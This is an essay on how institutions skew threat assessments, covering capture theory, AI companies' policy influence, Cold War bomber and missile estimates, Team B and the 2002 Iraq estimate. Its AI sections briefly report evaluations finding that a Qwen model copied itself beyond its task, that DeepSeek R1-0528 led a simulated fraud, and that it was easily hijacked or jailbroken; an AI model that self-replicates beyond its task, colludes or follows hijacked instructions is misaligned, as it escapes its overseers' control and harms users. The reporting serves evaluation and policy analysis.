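# Institutional capture of threat assessment and what it means for estimates of AI risk

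## How an institution can shape the threats it reports

A threat assessment is a judgement, usually official or expert, of what could cause harm, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Armies and intelligence services have long assessed threats from foreign states, and governments, companies, nonprofits and universities now assess threats from artificial intelligence (AI). An organisation employs, funds or commissions the people who make each assessment, and scholars have argued for decades about how much it influences which dangers they put first and how large they judge them to be.

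Two 2025 evaluations of R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, show how institutions can report different threats from the same model. In July, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported tests for deception, self-replication and collusion between AI agents, among other things, and found R1-0528 the most dangerous model in a simulated online fraud. In September, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office, published its results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It reported that attackers could easily hijack the model or talk it out of its safeguards, and that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The two evaluations did not contradict each other, and both found the safeguards weak. But the Shanghai researchers did not test for party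 narratives, and CAISI's findings included nothing on self-replication or collusion, so someone who read only one report would get a different idea of what to fear depending on which one it was.

### Capture, inflation, deflation and politicisation

The idea of capture comes from the study of regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation and has it run mainly for its own benefit. He tested this partly on the truck weight limits that every American state had by the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Limits were looser in states where the average railway haul was long, because trucks threatened railways less there. They were also looser in states with more farm trucks and better roads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railway station,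 but only 7,000 on trucks that served two or more. Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but the idea is still associated with him.

Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that it had become too easy to allege regulatory capture. Stigler had advised scholars to deduce a policy's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss reply that an industry can gain from a rule by coincidence, through bureaucratic drift, or because a rule that serves the public also suits the industry. They say anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could refute, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry acted intentionally in a way that plausibly caused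 an appreciable part of the shift. They accept that this standard will miss some real cases. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They consider weak capture more common.

A threat assessment is captured when it is systematically skewed towards the interests of the institution that produces it, or of a party on which that institution depends. The test for capture has to drop its requirement of intent here, since an analyst can skew an estimate without noticing. The rest of the test still applies, but the baseline is difficult to set because somebody has to judge what a disinterested assessor with the same evidence would have concluded.

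The term "threat inflation" became common in the debate over the Iraq war, when Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, applied it to the campaign to sell the invasion. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define it as an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify", so identifying it requires a disinterested analysis for comparison. They sort the explanations into four families, and only one of them, domestic politics, depends mainly on the interests of institutions. Psychologists point to ordinary biases in reasoning, and constructivists to national identity and norms. Realists, who explain foreign policy by states' search for security, argue that leaders who cannot know an adversary's intentions plan for the worst, and that hindsight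 makes their caution look like exaggeration. An estimate that turned out too high is therefore weak evidence of capture.

A broader definition of threat inflation does not require elites or a deliberate attempt. It covers any presentation of a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports, even one that contains no lies. The Cato Institute gives the example of someone who warns beginners on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches by telling true stories of skiers who died in the Canadian Rockies. The speaker names a possible danger but leaves out its probability. Cato is a libertarian think tank that favours a restrained American foreign policy, so it has its own interest in the subject. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) distinguishes deliberate inflation from genuine emphasis on a threat to get people to act, though this distinction is harder to apply to a given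 speech than to define.

Threat deflation means presenting a danger as smaller or more doubtful than the evidence supports, or omitting it. The Cato chapter also gives a rough rule for when to expect inflation or deflation. If the response to a threat would benefit a few people and spread the costs over everyone, those few will talk the threat up, and governments will tend to spend heavily on it. If the response would concentrate the costs and spread the benefits, little may happen. Under this rule, we would expect AI developers to play down dangers that call for limits on AI developers, and to speak more freely about dangers that call for government contracts. This is only a prediction, and some of the companies' own warnings fit it badly.

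Politicisation is pressure, open or indirect, that makes analysts' findings fit a policy already preferred. The political scientist Joshua Rovner complained in SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, an interview about his book, that it is "a word we use all the time without defining it". In an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he distinguishes two forms. In direct politicisation, officials bully analysts into supplying the answer they want. In indirect politicisation, they signal more subtly which answer they want and who will be rewarded for it; asking the same question repeatedly can be enough. Analysts can also politicise their own work by letting their policy preferences into it. Rovner treats neglect as a separate failing, in which policymakers ignore intelligence or pick out the parts they like, though the estimate itself may still be sound.

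### Where the influence gets in

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the main attempt to list the ways AI companies influence policy. It draws on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024, mostly with American academics, think-tank staff and people with experience in Congress. None of the interviewees then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each was shown a table of mechanisms drawn from research on capture and asked which ones mattered. The final list has 15 mechanisms. Agenda-setting, which means steering attention towards some problems and away from others, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academics in 10, and selectively releasing or withholding information in 9. Only four interviewees called donations important at the time, and none mentioned private threats.

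These figures count how many experts named a mechanism and don't measure how much any mechanism affected a decision. The table may also have prompted some of the answers. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. The majority feared regulation too weak to protect the public, and only three discussed Stigler's classic case, in which firms use rules against competitors. Still, three of the four mechanisms they named most often influence what officials know and think about, which is also how an interest would influence a threat estimate. It could do so at six points.

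An institution can shape the threats it reports by choosing which questions to ask. The White House's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate the most capable Chinese models and to assess "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems, among other tasks. An office with those orders will naturally count Chinese Communist Party narratives in the models' answers. Companies can also influence which questions get asked, by drawing attention to some uses of AI over others. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues in an interview that heavy attention to text and image generation lets uses in policing, warfare and surveillance go ignored. A narrow set of questions can give a skewed picture of the threats even if each answer is correct.

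Assessors are also limited by the evidence they can see. Few people outside government can watch a foreign missile site, and the Cato chapter infers that most information about military threats comes from governments or from analysts tied to them. AI companies are in a similar position. Interviewees cited how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 and how much academics depend on industry for computing power. Even when outsiders can test a model, the results depend on which tests are used. CAISI (2026) found that a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report. On CAISI's own set, which included unpublished tests, it matched a model released eight months earlier. CAISI committed to its set in advance, which gives some protection against picking tests by their results, but CAISI still chose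 the tests.

The available categories matter as much as the evidence, because a finding that fits no category tends to be left out of the summary. Shanghai AI Lab sorted its results into green, yellow and red zones according to what a model can do. Its researchers decided that this scheme could not capture collusion, which also depends on people and society, so they did not assign it a zone. The fraud result that made R1-0528 look worst therefore did not affect the headline finding that every model was in the green or yellow zone. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) found a broader version of this pattern in the language of 25 American texts on AI. Some government bodies described threats from an adversary that urgently called for exceptional measures. Others described risks with diffuse causes that ordinary regulation could address. The choice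 followed each body's mandate. Scientific and technical organisations mostly described a danger to humanity as a whole. The sample is small and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded it themselves, so the study is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how strong it is.

An institution also chooses the level at which a result counts as alarming. For self-replication, the Shanghai researchers set the red line at copying that causes widespread and critical disruption to digital infrastructure, and they acknowledged that tests in a closed environment cannot evaluate that. Their experiment therefore could not have shown that a model crossed this red line. CAISI used a comparison instead of a threshold. It reported that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions, but that ratio alone does not show how often the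 American models failed.

Institutions filter their findings again when they publish them. Officials can strip the caveats from the public version of a classified estimate. Rovner adds that agencies become reluctant to revisit bold statements once they have made them, and publication makes a retreat more embarrassing. Several of Wei's interviewees said that companies publicise examples of responsible use but withhold what they know about training data. In China, companies may have an incentive to keep quiet about risks. DIGITIMES, a technology trade paper, reported that Chinese firms tend not to publicise them because models with a dangerous reputation struggle to win over regulators and investors. This is a trade-press claim about motives and should be treated with caution.

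Finally, hiring and promotion can shape assessments, and their influence is the hardest to see from outside. An ambitious analyst can work out which conclusions are taken seriously. A policymaker may expect to join the industry later, though Wei's interviewees disagreed about whether this revolving door was yet a serious problem in AI. One interviewee described asking a small group of sharp critics of corporate influence, at an academic conference on fairness and accountability, how many had ever been affiliated with the AI company DeepMind. A large share had. The anecdote illustrates how common such ties are, but the people who had them still criticised the industry.

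### Two rival explanations

From outside, self-selection can look like influence, because people join institutions that share their existing views. Someone who already thinks a rival power is dangerous is more likely to apply to a defence ministry, and someone who fears uncontrollable AI is more likely to apply to a safety nonprofit. Funders select too. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that industry can support people whose commitments "happen to line up with theirs" instead of paying anyone to change sides. This will tilt the published literature toward the funders' views even if every scholar they support is sincere.

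If an institution's estimates differ from others' only because of who chooses to work there, an analyst's estimates should be much the same before and after taking the job. If the institution influences its staff, their estimates should drift after hiring, or shift across the whole staff when the institution's interests change but its personnel do not. Records good enough to check this are rare. A single survey showing that people in one profession worry more than people in another cannot distinguish selection from influence, because either could produce that result.

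The other alternative is a legitimate division of labour. An army is supposed to look for enemies and a standards agency for faults in products, so it is neither surprising nor scandalous when each finds what it was set up to find. The Cato chapter concedes that prudent warning is hard to tell from inflation when warning is the speaker's job. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells find that agencies write according to their mandates, which is what a sensible division of labour would produce. Rivalry may even help, because if the army exaggerates an enemy to win money for more soldiers, the air force has a reason to correct it, since the money may come out of its own budget. The Cato chapter argues that this correction often fails, because information about threats is hard to obtain and most of the public has too little at stake to seek it out.

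Division of labour can explain why institutions study different dangers, but it does much less to explain why two institutions with the same evidence, asked for the same number, would each err in the direction that suits it. It also doesn't excuse a specialist institution that presents the danger it studies as the whole picture.

### Why an interest does not refute a claim

Showing that an institution has been captured in some way does not show that its estimate is wrong. The institution's interest is a reason to examine the estimate more closely, but rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy. Carpenter and Moss offer a comparison from criminal law: if neighbours heard a father and son quarrel bitterly days before the father's murder, detectives have a reason to investigate the son, but the quarrel alone does not give a jury grounds to convict him.

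If an office would announce a grave danger every year whether or not one existed, its announcement carries no information, and a listener should go back to whatever estimate the other evidence supports. That estimate may be high, and the office's motives are no reason to lower it. Real institutions are rarely so insensitive to the facts, so how much to discount their warnings has to be calculated. Where an institution publishes its data and methods, outsiders can check the work directly and its motives matter less.

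Motives are also too easy to find. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who saw a "lurking danger of tautology" in capture theory because every regulation moves money around, so a search for the winners will almost certainly find some. Similarly, a company that warns about its own product may be advertising how powerful the product is, and a company that says nothing may be protecting its sales. Because we could suspect the company's motives in either case, that suspicion is not evidence about the danger.

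A finding is more informative when it goes against the interests of the body that publishes it. Shanghai AI Lab reported that one of the Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, created more copies of itself than its task required in every trial, while the American company Anthropic's Claude models never did. That is not the ranking one would expect from national loyalty. Whether it went against the laboratory's own interests depends on how close the laboratory is to Alibaba.

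## American estimates of Soviet forces, 1954 to 1976

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AI catastrophe against the outcome, but historians can do this for American forecasts of Soviet bombers and missiles. The US government has declassified many of the forecasts, and analysts later worked out how many weapons the Soviet Union had on the dates they covered. The forecasts were National Intelligence Estimates, which the Director of Central Intelligence issued on behalf of all the intelligence agencies. In *Intentions and Capabilities*, a CIA collection of these documents, Steury (1996) explains that each estimate needed the agreement, or at least the informed dissent, of the other agencies, including the intelligence branches of the Army, Navy and Air Force. An agency that disagreed could put its own view in a footnote. The estimates therefore show how organisations with different interests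 interpreted much the same evidence in the same month.

In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study of the period, Bird and Bird point out that National Security Council directives in the 1950s confined the CIA to economic and scientific intelligence and left military intelligence to the armed services. The Air Force therefore had the job of counting Soviet bombers and missiles while it sought money for its own.

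### The bomber gap

The Soviet Union first showed the M-4, a four-engined jet bomber Americans called the Bison, in 1954. On 13 July 1955, at Moscow's Aviation Day, American air attachés saw ten Bisons fly past, then nine, then another nine. Air Force Intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they flew, which implied a fleet of more than fifty. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an official history, concludes that the same ten aircraft apparently circled the reviewing stand in different formations and were probably the only Bisons in existence. Fred Kaplan, a journalist whose account Bird and Bird reprint, notes that nobody ever confirmed this theory.

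The air show seemed to support a forecast that Air Force analysts were already making by other means. The Bisons came from a single factory, the Fili plant in Moscow, and analysts calculated its floor space using German aerial photographs from the Second World War. They assumed that the plant worked two shifts, that its output would rise along the same "learning curve" as an American aircraft factory's, and that the Soviets would build a second plant once the first reached its peak. These assumptions gave a forecast of about 500 bombers by the early 1960s, which the 1956 National Intelligence Estimate adopted. At one point the Air Force predicted 600 to 800. American targeting studies had separately concluded that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to attack every target that American intelligence believed they wanted to hit. According to Kaplan, analysts came to accept whatever evidence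 fitted this supposed aim, even when other evidence suggested otherwise.

In an estimate of March 1956, which the CIA history reprints, the estimators warned that the evidence was incomplete and sometimes fragmentary, and that they had relied partly on their own judgement of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They added that Moscow might decide to concentrate on missiles instead, which it did.

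A CIA office that was not responsible for counting bombers challenged the forecast. Edward Proctor's economic analysts were estimating Soviet military spending, which gave them access to the data on aircraft production. They were used to reading serial numbers on Soviet factory goods, so they read the tail numbers in photographs of Bisons the same way. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings, which gave the date of manufacture, showed that the factory would not have had time to build the missing aircraft. The Air Force had assumed that Bisons were built in batches of ten. Proctor's team concluded that the batches were of five and that the official estimate was about double the true number.

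Air Force officers reasonably objected that the sample of tail numbers was too small to outweigh all the other evidence. But their budget was at stake as well as their reputation, because a large Soviet bomber fleet was an argument for a large American one and for giving the Air Force a bigger share of defence spending at the expense of the Army and Navy. Army Intelligence sided with the CIA.

The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 of another heavy bomber, the Bear, in service throughout the Cold War. The CIA history finds that the agencies significantly overstated heavy bomber production from 1955 to the end of 1957, and that their projections were close to reality by 1958. It credits the improvement to better analytical methods and new sources, including the first photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956.

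*National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*, published in the journal *The Strategy Bridge* in 2022, attributes the error to mirror-imaging, an explanation that doesn't involve budgets. American analysts assumed that the Soviets would want a large fleet of long-range bombers because the Americans had one. This explains well why every agency at first accepted the high forecast, but not why the Air Force defended it against the evidence from the tail numbers while the Army, its rival for money, accepted the lower figure.

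### The missile gap

The Soviets announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In Kaplan's account, this ended the dispute over bombers because the estimators could now drop the bomber forecast but keep the belief behind it, that Moscow wanted a large nuclear force aimed at the United States. In November they forecast that the Soviets would have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 with a crash programme. Kaplan found no solid evidence for the figure. He argues that Air Force Intelligence had in effect replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number, and that the CIA's analysts accepted it.

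Soviet officials encouraged the mistake, so part of it had nothing to do with any American agency's budget. In February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. In June two of the CIA's leading missile analysts accepted the claim as fact.

By the summer of 1958 CIA scientists had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests, and none for some time. Some Air Force Intelligence officers thought the CIA was missing tests, and they worried that a lower estimate would endanger the large missile programme the Air Force was advocating. Colonel Thomas Lanphier brought their complaint to Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force who hoped to win the presidency in 1960. Lanphier had once been Symington's assistant and now worked for the president of Convair, which built the Atlas ICBM. In August 1958 Symington took him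 to see Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, and Lanphier told Dulles that CIA staff were misleading him about the number of tests.

A year later Dulles asked an outside panel, under Laurence Hyland of the Hughes Aircraft company, to review the evidence. At its previous meeting, in November 1958, the panel had expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 more tests by July 1959. They carried out 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace and was not a crash effort. Its members included a general from the Air Force's missile division and several defence contractors, who stood to gain from a more alarming answer, so this conclusion carried more weight than the same one from the Army would have. The panel's forecast of missile numbers was still far too high. It thought that the Soviets could have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962, but in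 mid-1963 they had 91 launchers.

The next estimate caused trouble in Congress. In January 1960 the Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, testified that there was no missile gap, because analysts were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing a week later by demanding to know why the basis of the estimates had changed. He had some reason to ask, since the new basis would also have suited a government that wanted to spend less on missiles. Dulles answered that the CIA also had more evidence than before.

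The Air Force kept its own list of suspected launch sites and used it to brief the intelligence chiefs, without showing its evidence to the committee of missile specialists from all the agencies. The committee's chairman, Colonel Earl McFarland, was an Air Force officer himself but had to demand a written copy of the briefing. By April 1960 a working group had gone through about 95 possible locations. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam, and rated four as possible and none as probable.

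The August 1960 estimate, titled *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* in the State Department's edition, sets out the disagreement. It reports no direct evidence of how fast the Soviets were making ICBMs, and no positively identified operational launch site apart from the test range. It therefore bases three illustrative programmes on Soviet strategic ideas, general knowledge of Soviet production and a sense of the ICBM programme's pace. Dulles chose programme A, with 400 launchers by mid-1963. The Air Force's intelligence chief chose programme B, with 700. The Army and Navy chose programme C, with 200, while officials from the State Department and the Pentagon placed themselves between A and B. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the same agencies' figures for mid-1961 as 200 from the Air Force, 150 from the CIA and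 50 from the Army and Navy, against an actual Soviet total of four.

The disagreement lasted through two more estimates, though all the figures fell. These were the forecasts for mid-1963, when the true number was 91:

| Date of estimate | Air Force | CIA or majority view | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 700 | 400 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 550 | 150 to 300 | 100 to 200 |
| September 1961 | about 250 | 75 to 125 | 75 to 125 |

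The CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, whose once-classified history Bird and Bird also reprint, counted 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and judged that they supported the short-term interests of the individual services. Under programme B, Soviet planners could be confident by mid-1961 of crippling most of the airbases of Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, in one salvo, while under programme C they could devastate American cities but not the bomber force. Programme B was therefore a much better argument for buying more Air Force missiles quickly. The Army and Navy competed for the same money, so they had a reason to prefer programme C.

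These interests predict the order of the forecasts very well, but they don't explain why all of them were too high. The Army and Navy overestimated the Soviet force of mid-1961 more than twelvefold, although a low number suited them. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its figure was almost forty times too high. It was not wholly disinterested either, since Kaplan describes its analysts as eager to break into strategic estimating, and proving the Air Force wrong was a good way to do so. All the agencies relied on the same thin evidence and assumed that the Soviets would widely deploy the first ICBM they had tested. That missile, the SS-6, was too cumbersome. Crews could not keep it fueled for long and it needed enormous support facilities, so Moscow deployed only a few and waited for a better model.

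The Army's argument was the best in the document, even though the Army had an interest in a low number. Its intelligence chief wrote in a footnote that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that setting it aside as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". CIA analysts had been puzzling over the same point. Using information from American contractors, they estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories, and they could find no sign of these. Gaps in U-2 coverage could explain the lack of identified launch sites, but not the failure to detect an effort on that scale. The Air Force answered that American intelligence was failing to collect the evidence.

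Settling the dispute over the missile gap required photographs of most of the places where missiles might be. The U-2 could not provide them. President Eisenhower had stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy because he was worried about arms control talks and Soviet protests, and on 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph several of the suspected sites. In August 1960 the first successful camera flight of CORONA, a secret satellite programme, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. In May 1961 Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force barely existed. By that summer photographs had identified some real sites and ruled out many suspected ones.

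On 21 September 1961 the estimators issued a new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 ICBM launchers, which they acknowledged was a "sharp downward revision", and forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, which turned out to be right. They left their figure for medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe, almost unchanged at 250 to 300 launchers because the new evidence confirmed it. The Air Force dissented again, holding that the Soviets already had about 50 ICBM launchers in mid-1961 and would have about 250 two years later, although it had cut its own figure by more than half since June. Satellites had covered only a little more than half of the most likely deployment areas, so the Air Force could still argue that the rest held undiscovered missiles.

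In the nearly four years after the forecast of November 1957, the government began or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Any claim about a gap depends on estimates of both sides, including present claims about how far China lags in AI, and Americans were also wrong about their own side. Publicity about failed launches made the American programme look worse than it was. Bird and Bird conclude that the United States was ahead by 1961 and probably as early as 1959.

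### Team B

In the 1960s the estimators underestimated the number of Soviet ICBM launchers by about as much as their predecessors had overestimated it in the 1950s. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, they did so because they failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force. The error was much smaller as a share of the Soviet force, which had grown enormously, but the estimates were too low for years, and critics of the CIA had good reason to complain.

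The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who advised the White House on intelligence, took up their complaint. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* traces the A-B Team experiment to the board's opinion that the estimates had been understating Soviet progress. The board wrote to President Ford about this in August 1975. William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, suggested with the backing of all the agency chiefs that the board first examine an estimate already under way. The board did so, found weaknesses, and in April 1976 again proposed an experiment in "competitive analysis". By then Ford had replaced Colby with George H. W. Bush. When an aide asked Bush to approve the ground rules, he replied "let her fly!! OK.", according to the notes to the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment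 in Competitive Analysis*.

In May 1976 the CIA embarrassed itself by doubling its estimate of Soviet defence spending. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, told President Ford that the CIA had underestimated the Soviets' spending and overestimated their efficiency, and that this made no difference to the strength of their forces. He said he would brief the press "to put the right spin on it". The revised figure meant that the Soviets were paying twice as much as the CIA had thought for the same weapons, but the headline was that the CIA had missed half of their defence budget.

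Bush's experiment gave two teams the same classified data. Team A consisted of analysts from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Team B, best known for its report on Soviet aims, consisted of outsiders led by the historian Richard Pipes. In *Team B Intelligence Coups*, Mitchell (2006) names Paul Nitze, Daniel Graham, William Van Cleave and Paul Wolfowitz among its main members. He describes the team as stacked with hard-liners, several of whom had ties to the Committee on the Present Danger, a pressure group for higher defence spending. The choice of members largely determined the team's alarming conclusion, without any need to pressure them.

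Team B's instructions biased the exercise further. In the copy of its report that the National Institute for Public Policy reprints in *From the Archives* (2025), Team B describes its task as deciding "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than the official estimates allowed. An advocate can usually make a good case for a false claim, so a yes was weak evidence of what the Soviets wanted. Nobody asked Team B whether a good case could be made that the estimates were too high. Team B labeled the report as its own view and one part of an experiment, but a reader who skipped this would have taken it for a second opinion.

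Team B concluded that the official estimates had misread the motives behind Soviet weapons programmes and had therefore consistently understated the threat. It gave less weight than Team A to hard evidence of what the Soviets had, and more to its reading of what they intended. The best-known example concerns American missile submarines, which were hard to attack because an enemy had to hear them first. A Soviet device that could find them by other means would have been a serious danger. American intelligence had found no such device in service, but Team B suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some and would deploy more in the next few years.

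A failed search should normally lower the odds that a device exists. Let *d* be the probability that American intelligence would have found such a device if the Soviets had deployed one, and assume that it would have found nothing if they had not. A search that finds nothing should then multiply the odds that the device exists by 1 − *d*. If *d* is one half, the odds halve. If *d* is close to zero, because the Soviets could hide such things well, the odds hardly move, but no value of *d* makes them rise. Silence can be suspicious in special cases, such as when scientists who have been publishing on a subject all stop at once, but Mitchell quotes no argument of that kind from Team B. The same reasoning supports the analysts who had doubted the missile gap in 1960. Half a million construction workers are hard to hide, so *d* was high, and finding no trace of them was strong evidence against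 a large programme.

Team B's forecasts were also too high where a later count could test them. It predicted that the Soviets would probably have built about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and in 1984 they had 235. The forecast was a little more than twice the actual number, a much smaller error than the Air Force's errors over ICBMs. Mitchell doesn't report what Team A predicted, so the comparison doesn't show that the CIA did better. Team B also described the Soviet economy as large and expanding, which looked much less plausible a decade later.

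Most accounts of Team B's behaviour come from the people it attacked. Sidney Graybeal of the CIA said that Pipes and Nitze had browbeaten and ridiculed the agency's mid-level analysts. Ray Cline, a former deputy director of the agency, called the exercise a kangaroo court. Another senior official complained that Team B's members leaked constantly to the press, and Stansfield Turner, who succeeded Bush, thought that the CIA's analysts had taken more extreme positions in self-defence. These witnesses were defending their own institution, but the leaks are harder to dismiss, because they made one side's conclusions public while the argument was still going on. The CIA had planned a more orderly process. Its *Status of the A Team* (1977) lists the steps: the teams exchanged comments on their first drafts face to face, revised them, and then presented their views to the heads of the intelligence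 agencies before those officials considered the year's estimate.

The Senate Intelligence Committee was less critical, finding that outside review of the estimates was a legitimate idea and that Team B had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical matters. It did not try to decide which team was right about the Soviet Union. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, treats the affair as a case of the Ford administration politicising intelligence. He finds that leaders' domestic political needs explain such cases better than organisations' habits do. The right was heavily attacking Ford's policy of easing tension with Moscow, and letting those critics review the CIA's work was one way to respond.

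Team B's central claim concerned what Soviet leaders wanted, so satellites could not correct it. The count of Backfires took eight years, while evidence about intentions took longer and remains open to argument. In later interviews summarised by the History News Network, Soviet officials recalled feeling insecure even when they had more ICBMs than the United States, because they thought American intentions were aggressive. People who ran an arms build-up have a motive to remember it as defensive, but the recollection fits badly with Team B's claim. Before this evidence emerged, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Team B had influenced the official estimates of Soviet intentions.

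Mitchell argues that Team B became a template for bypassing ordinary analysis. Political leaders who dislike the intelligence agencies' answer, he says, give the same data to a group of outsiders, who reach a more alarming one. Supporters then use that answer to win votes and money before anyone can test it, and the errors emerge years later. His next example is the Rumsfeld Commission of 1998, which assessed the ballistic missile threat to the United States. Floyd Spence, a Republican congressman who worked on its charter, openly compared it to Team B. Rumsfeld chaired it, and Wolfowitz, who had sat on Team B, was a member. Its report implied that Iran and North Korea were about five years from having ICBMs that could reach the United States, much sooner than the CIA thought. Republicans used the report to argue for a national missile defence. By 2003 neither country had such a missile.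 Mitchell also finds this pattern in a Pentagon unit that worked on Iraq before the 2003 invasion.

Mitchell picked exercises that had broken the rules of fair debate, so his examples cannot show how often a second team goes wrong. He also warns against concluding that competition between analysts always fails. The footnotes of August 1960 were competitive analysis too. Rival services argued from much the same evidence in one document, where every reader could compare their numbers. The two services that came closest to the truth were in the minority.

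## The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

On 1 October 2002, less than six months before the United States invaded Iraq, the American intelligence agencies approved a National Intelligence Estimate of Iraq's weapons. They had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and thought it had probably stocked between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agents. They also wrote that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. They had moderate confidence that it was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints their main conclusions.

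The invaders found no such arsenal. The Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report* notes that this undercut the main reason for the war. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The team found only a small number of old chemical munitions, though it thought Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume weapons work once UN sanctions ended. The agencies had been right that Iraq was building missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit.

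The agencies wrote the estimate in under three weeks, after four senators asked for it in September ahead of a debate on going to war. Officials would ideally have taken three months, but they assembled the text from existing papers and skipped the usual review by outside experts. One of them later said outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus". The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concluded that most of the main judgements went further than the evidence or had no support in it. Most of what the analysts knew about Iraq's weapons dated from before the Gulf War of 1991.

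### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgement depended heavily on Iraq's attempt to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy, which American intelligence learned about in 2001. Each tube was 900 millimetres long and 81 millimetres across, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it, as a gas, inside a thin-walled tube called a rotor, and only a strong material can withstand the speed. The UN had therefore forbidden Iraq to import such tubes.

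On 10 April 2001 the CIA reported that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". This judgement came largely from one centrifuge analyst. The next day the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories where the government's nuclear experts work, published a different judgement. Its analysts pointed out that the tubes were half as wide as the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990, and that Iraq did not seem to be buying the other parts. Iraqi agents were also haggling over the price with several suppliers, which looked more like an ordinary military purchase than a secret nuclear one.

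In May the Energy Department found that the tubes were suited to making rockets. Iraq had been making 81-millimetre rockets from tubes of the same alloy and dimensions since at least 1989, when it had 160,000 such tubes. In 1996 it declared the remaining 66,737 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors. In August the department added that the tubes' walls were more than three times as thick as those of any known aluminium rotor. It called their use in centrifuges "credible but unlikely".

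The CIA argued in July 2001 that the tubes matched a centrifuge that the German scientist Gernot Zippe had designed in the 1950s. Only the inner diameter came close. The walls were more than three times as thick as in Zippe's design, and the tubes were more than twice as long. Over the next year the CIA produced at least nine more papers on the tubes without adding to its argument. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not challenge them. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, testified that he did not hear of the dispute until mid-September 2002, almost a year and a half after it began.

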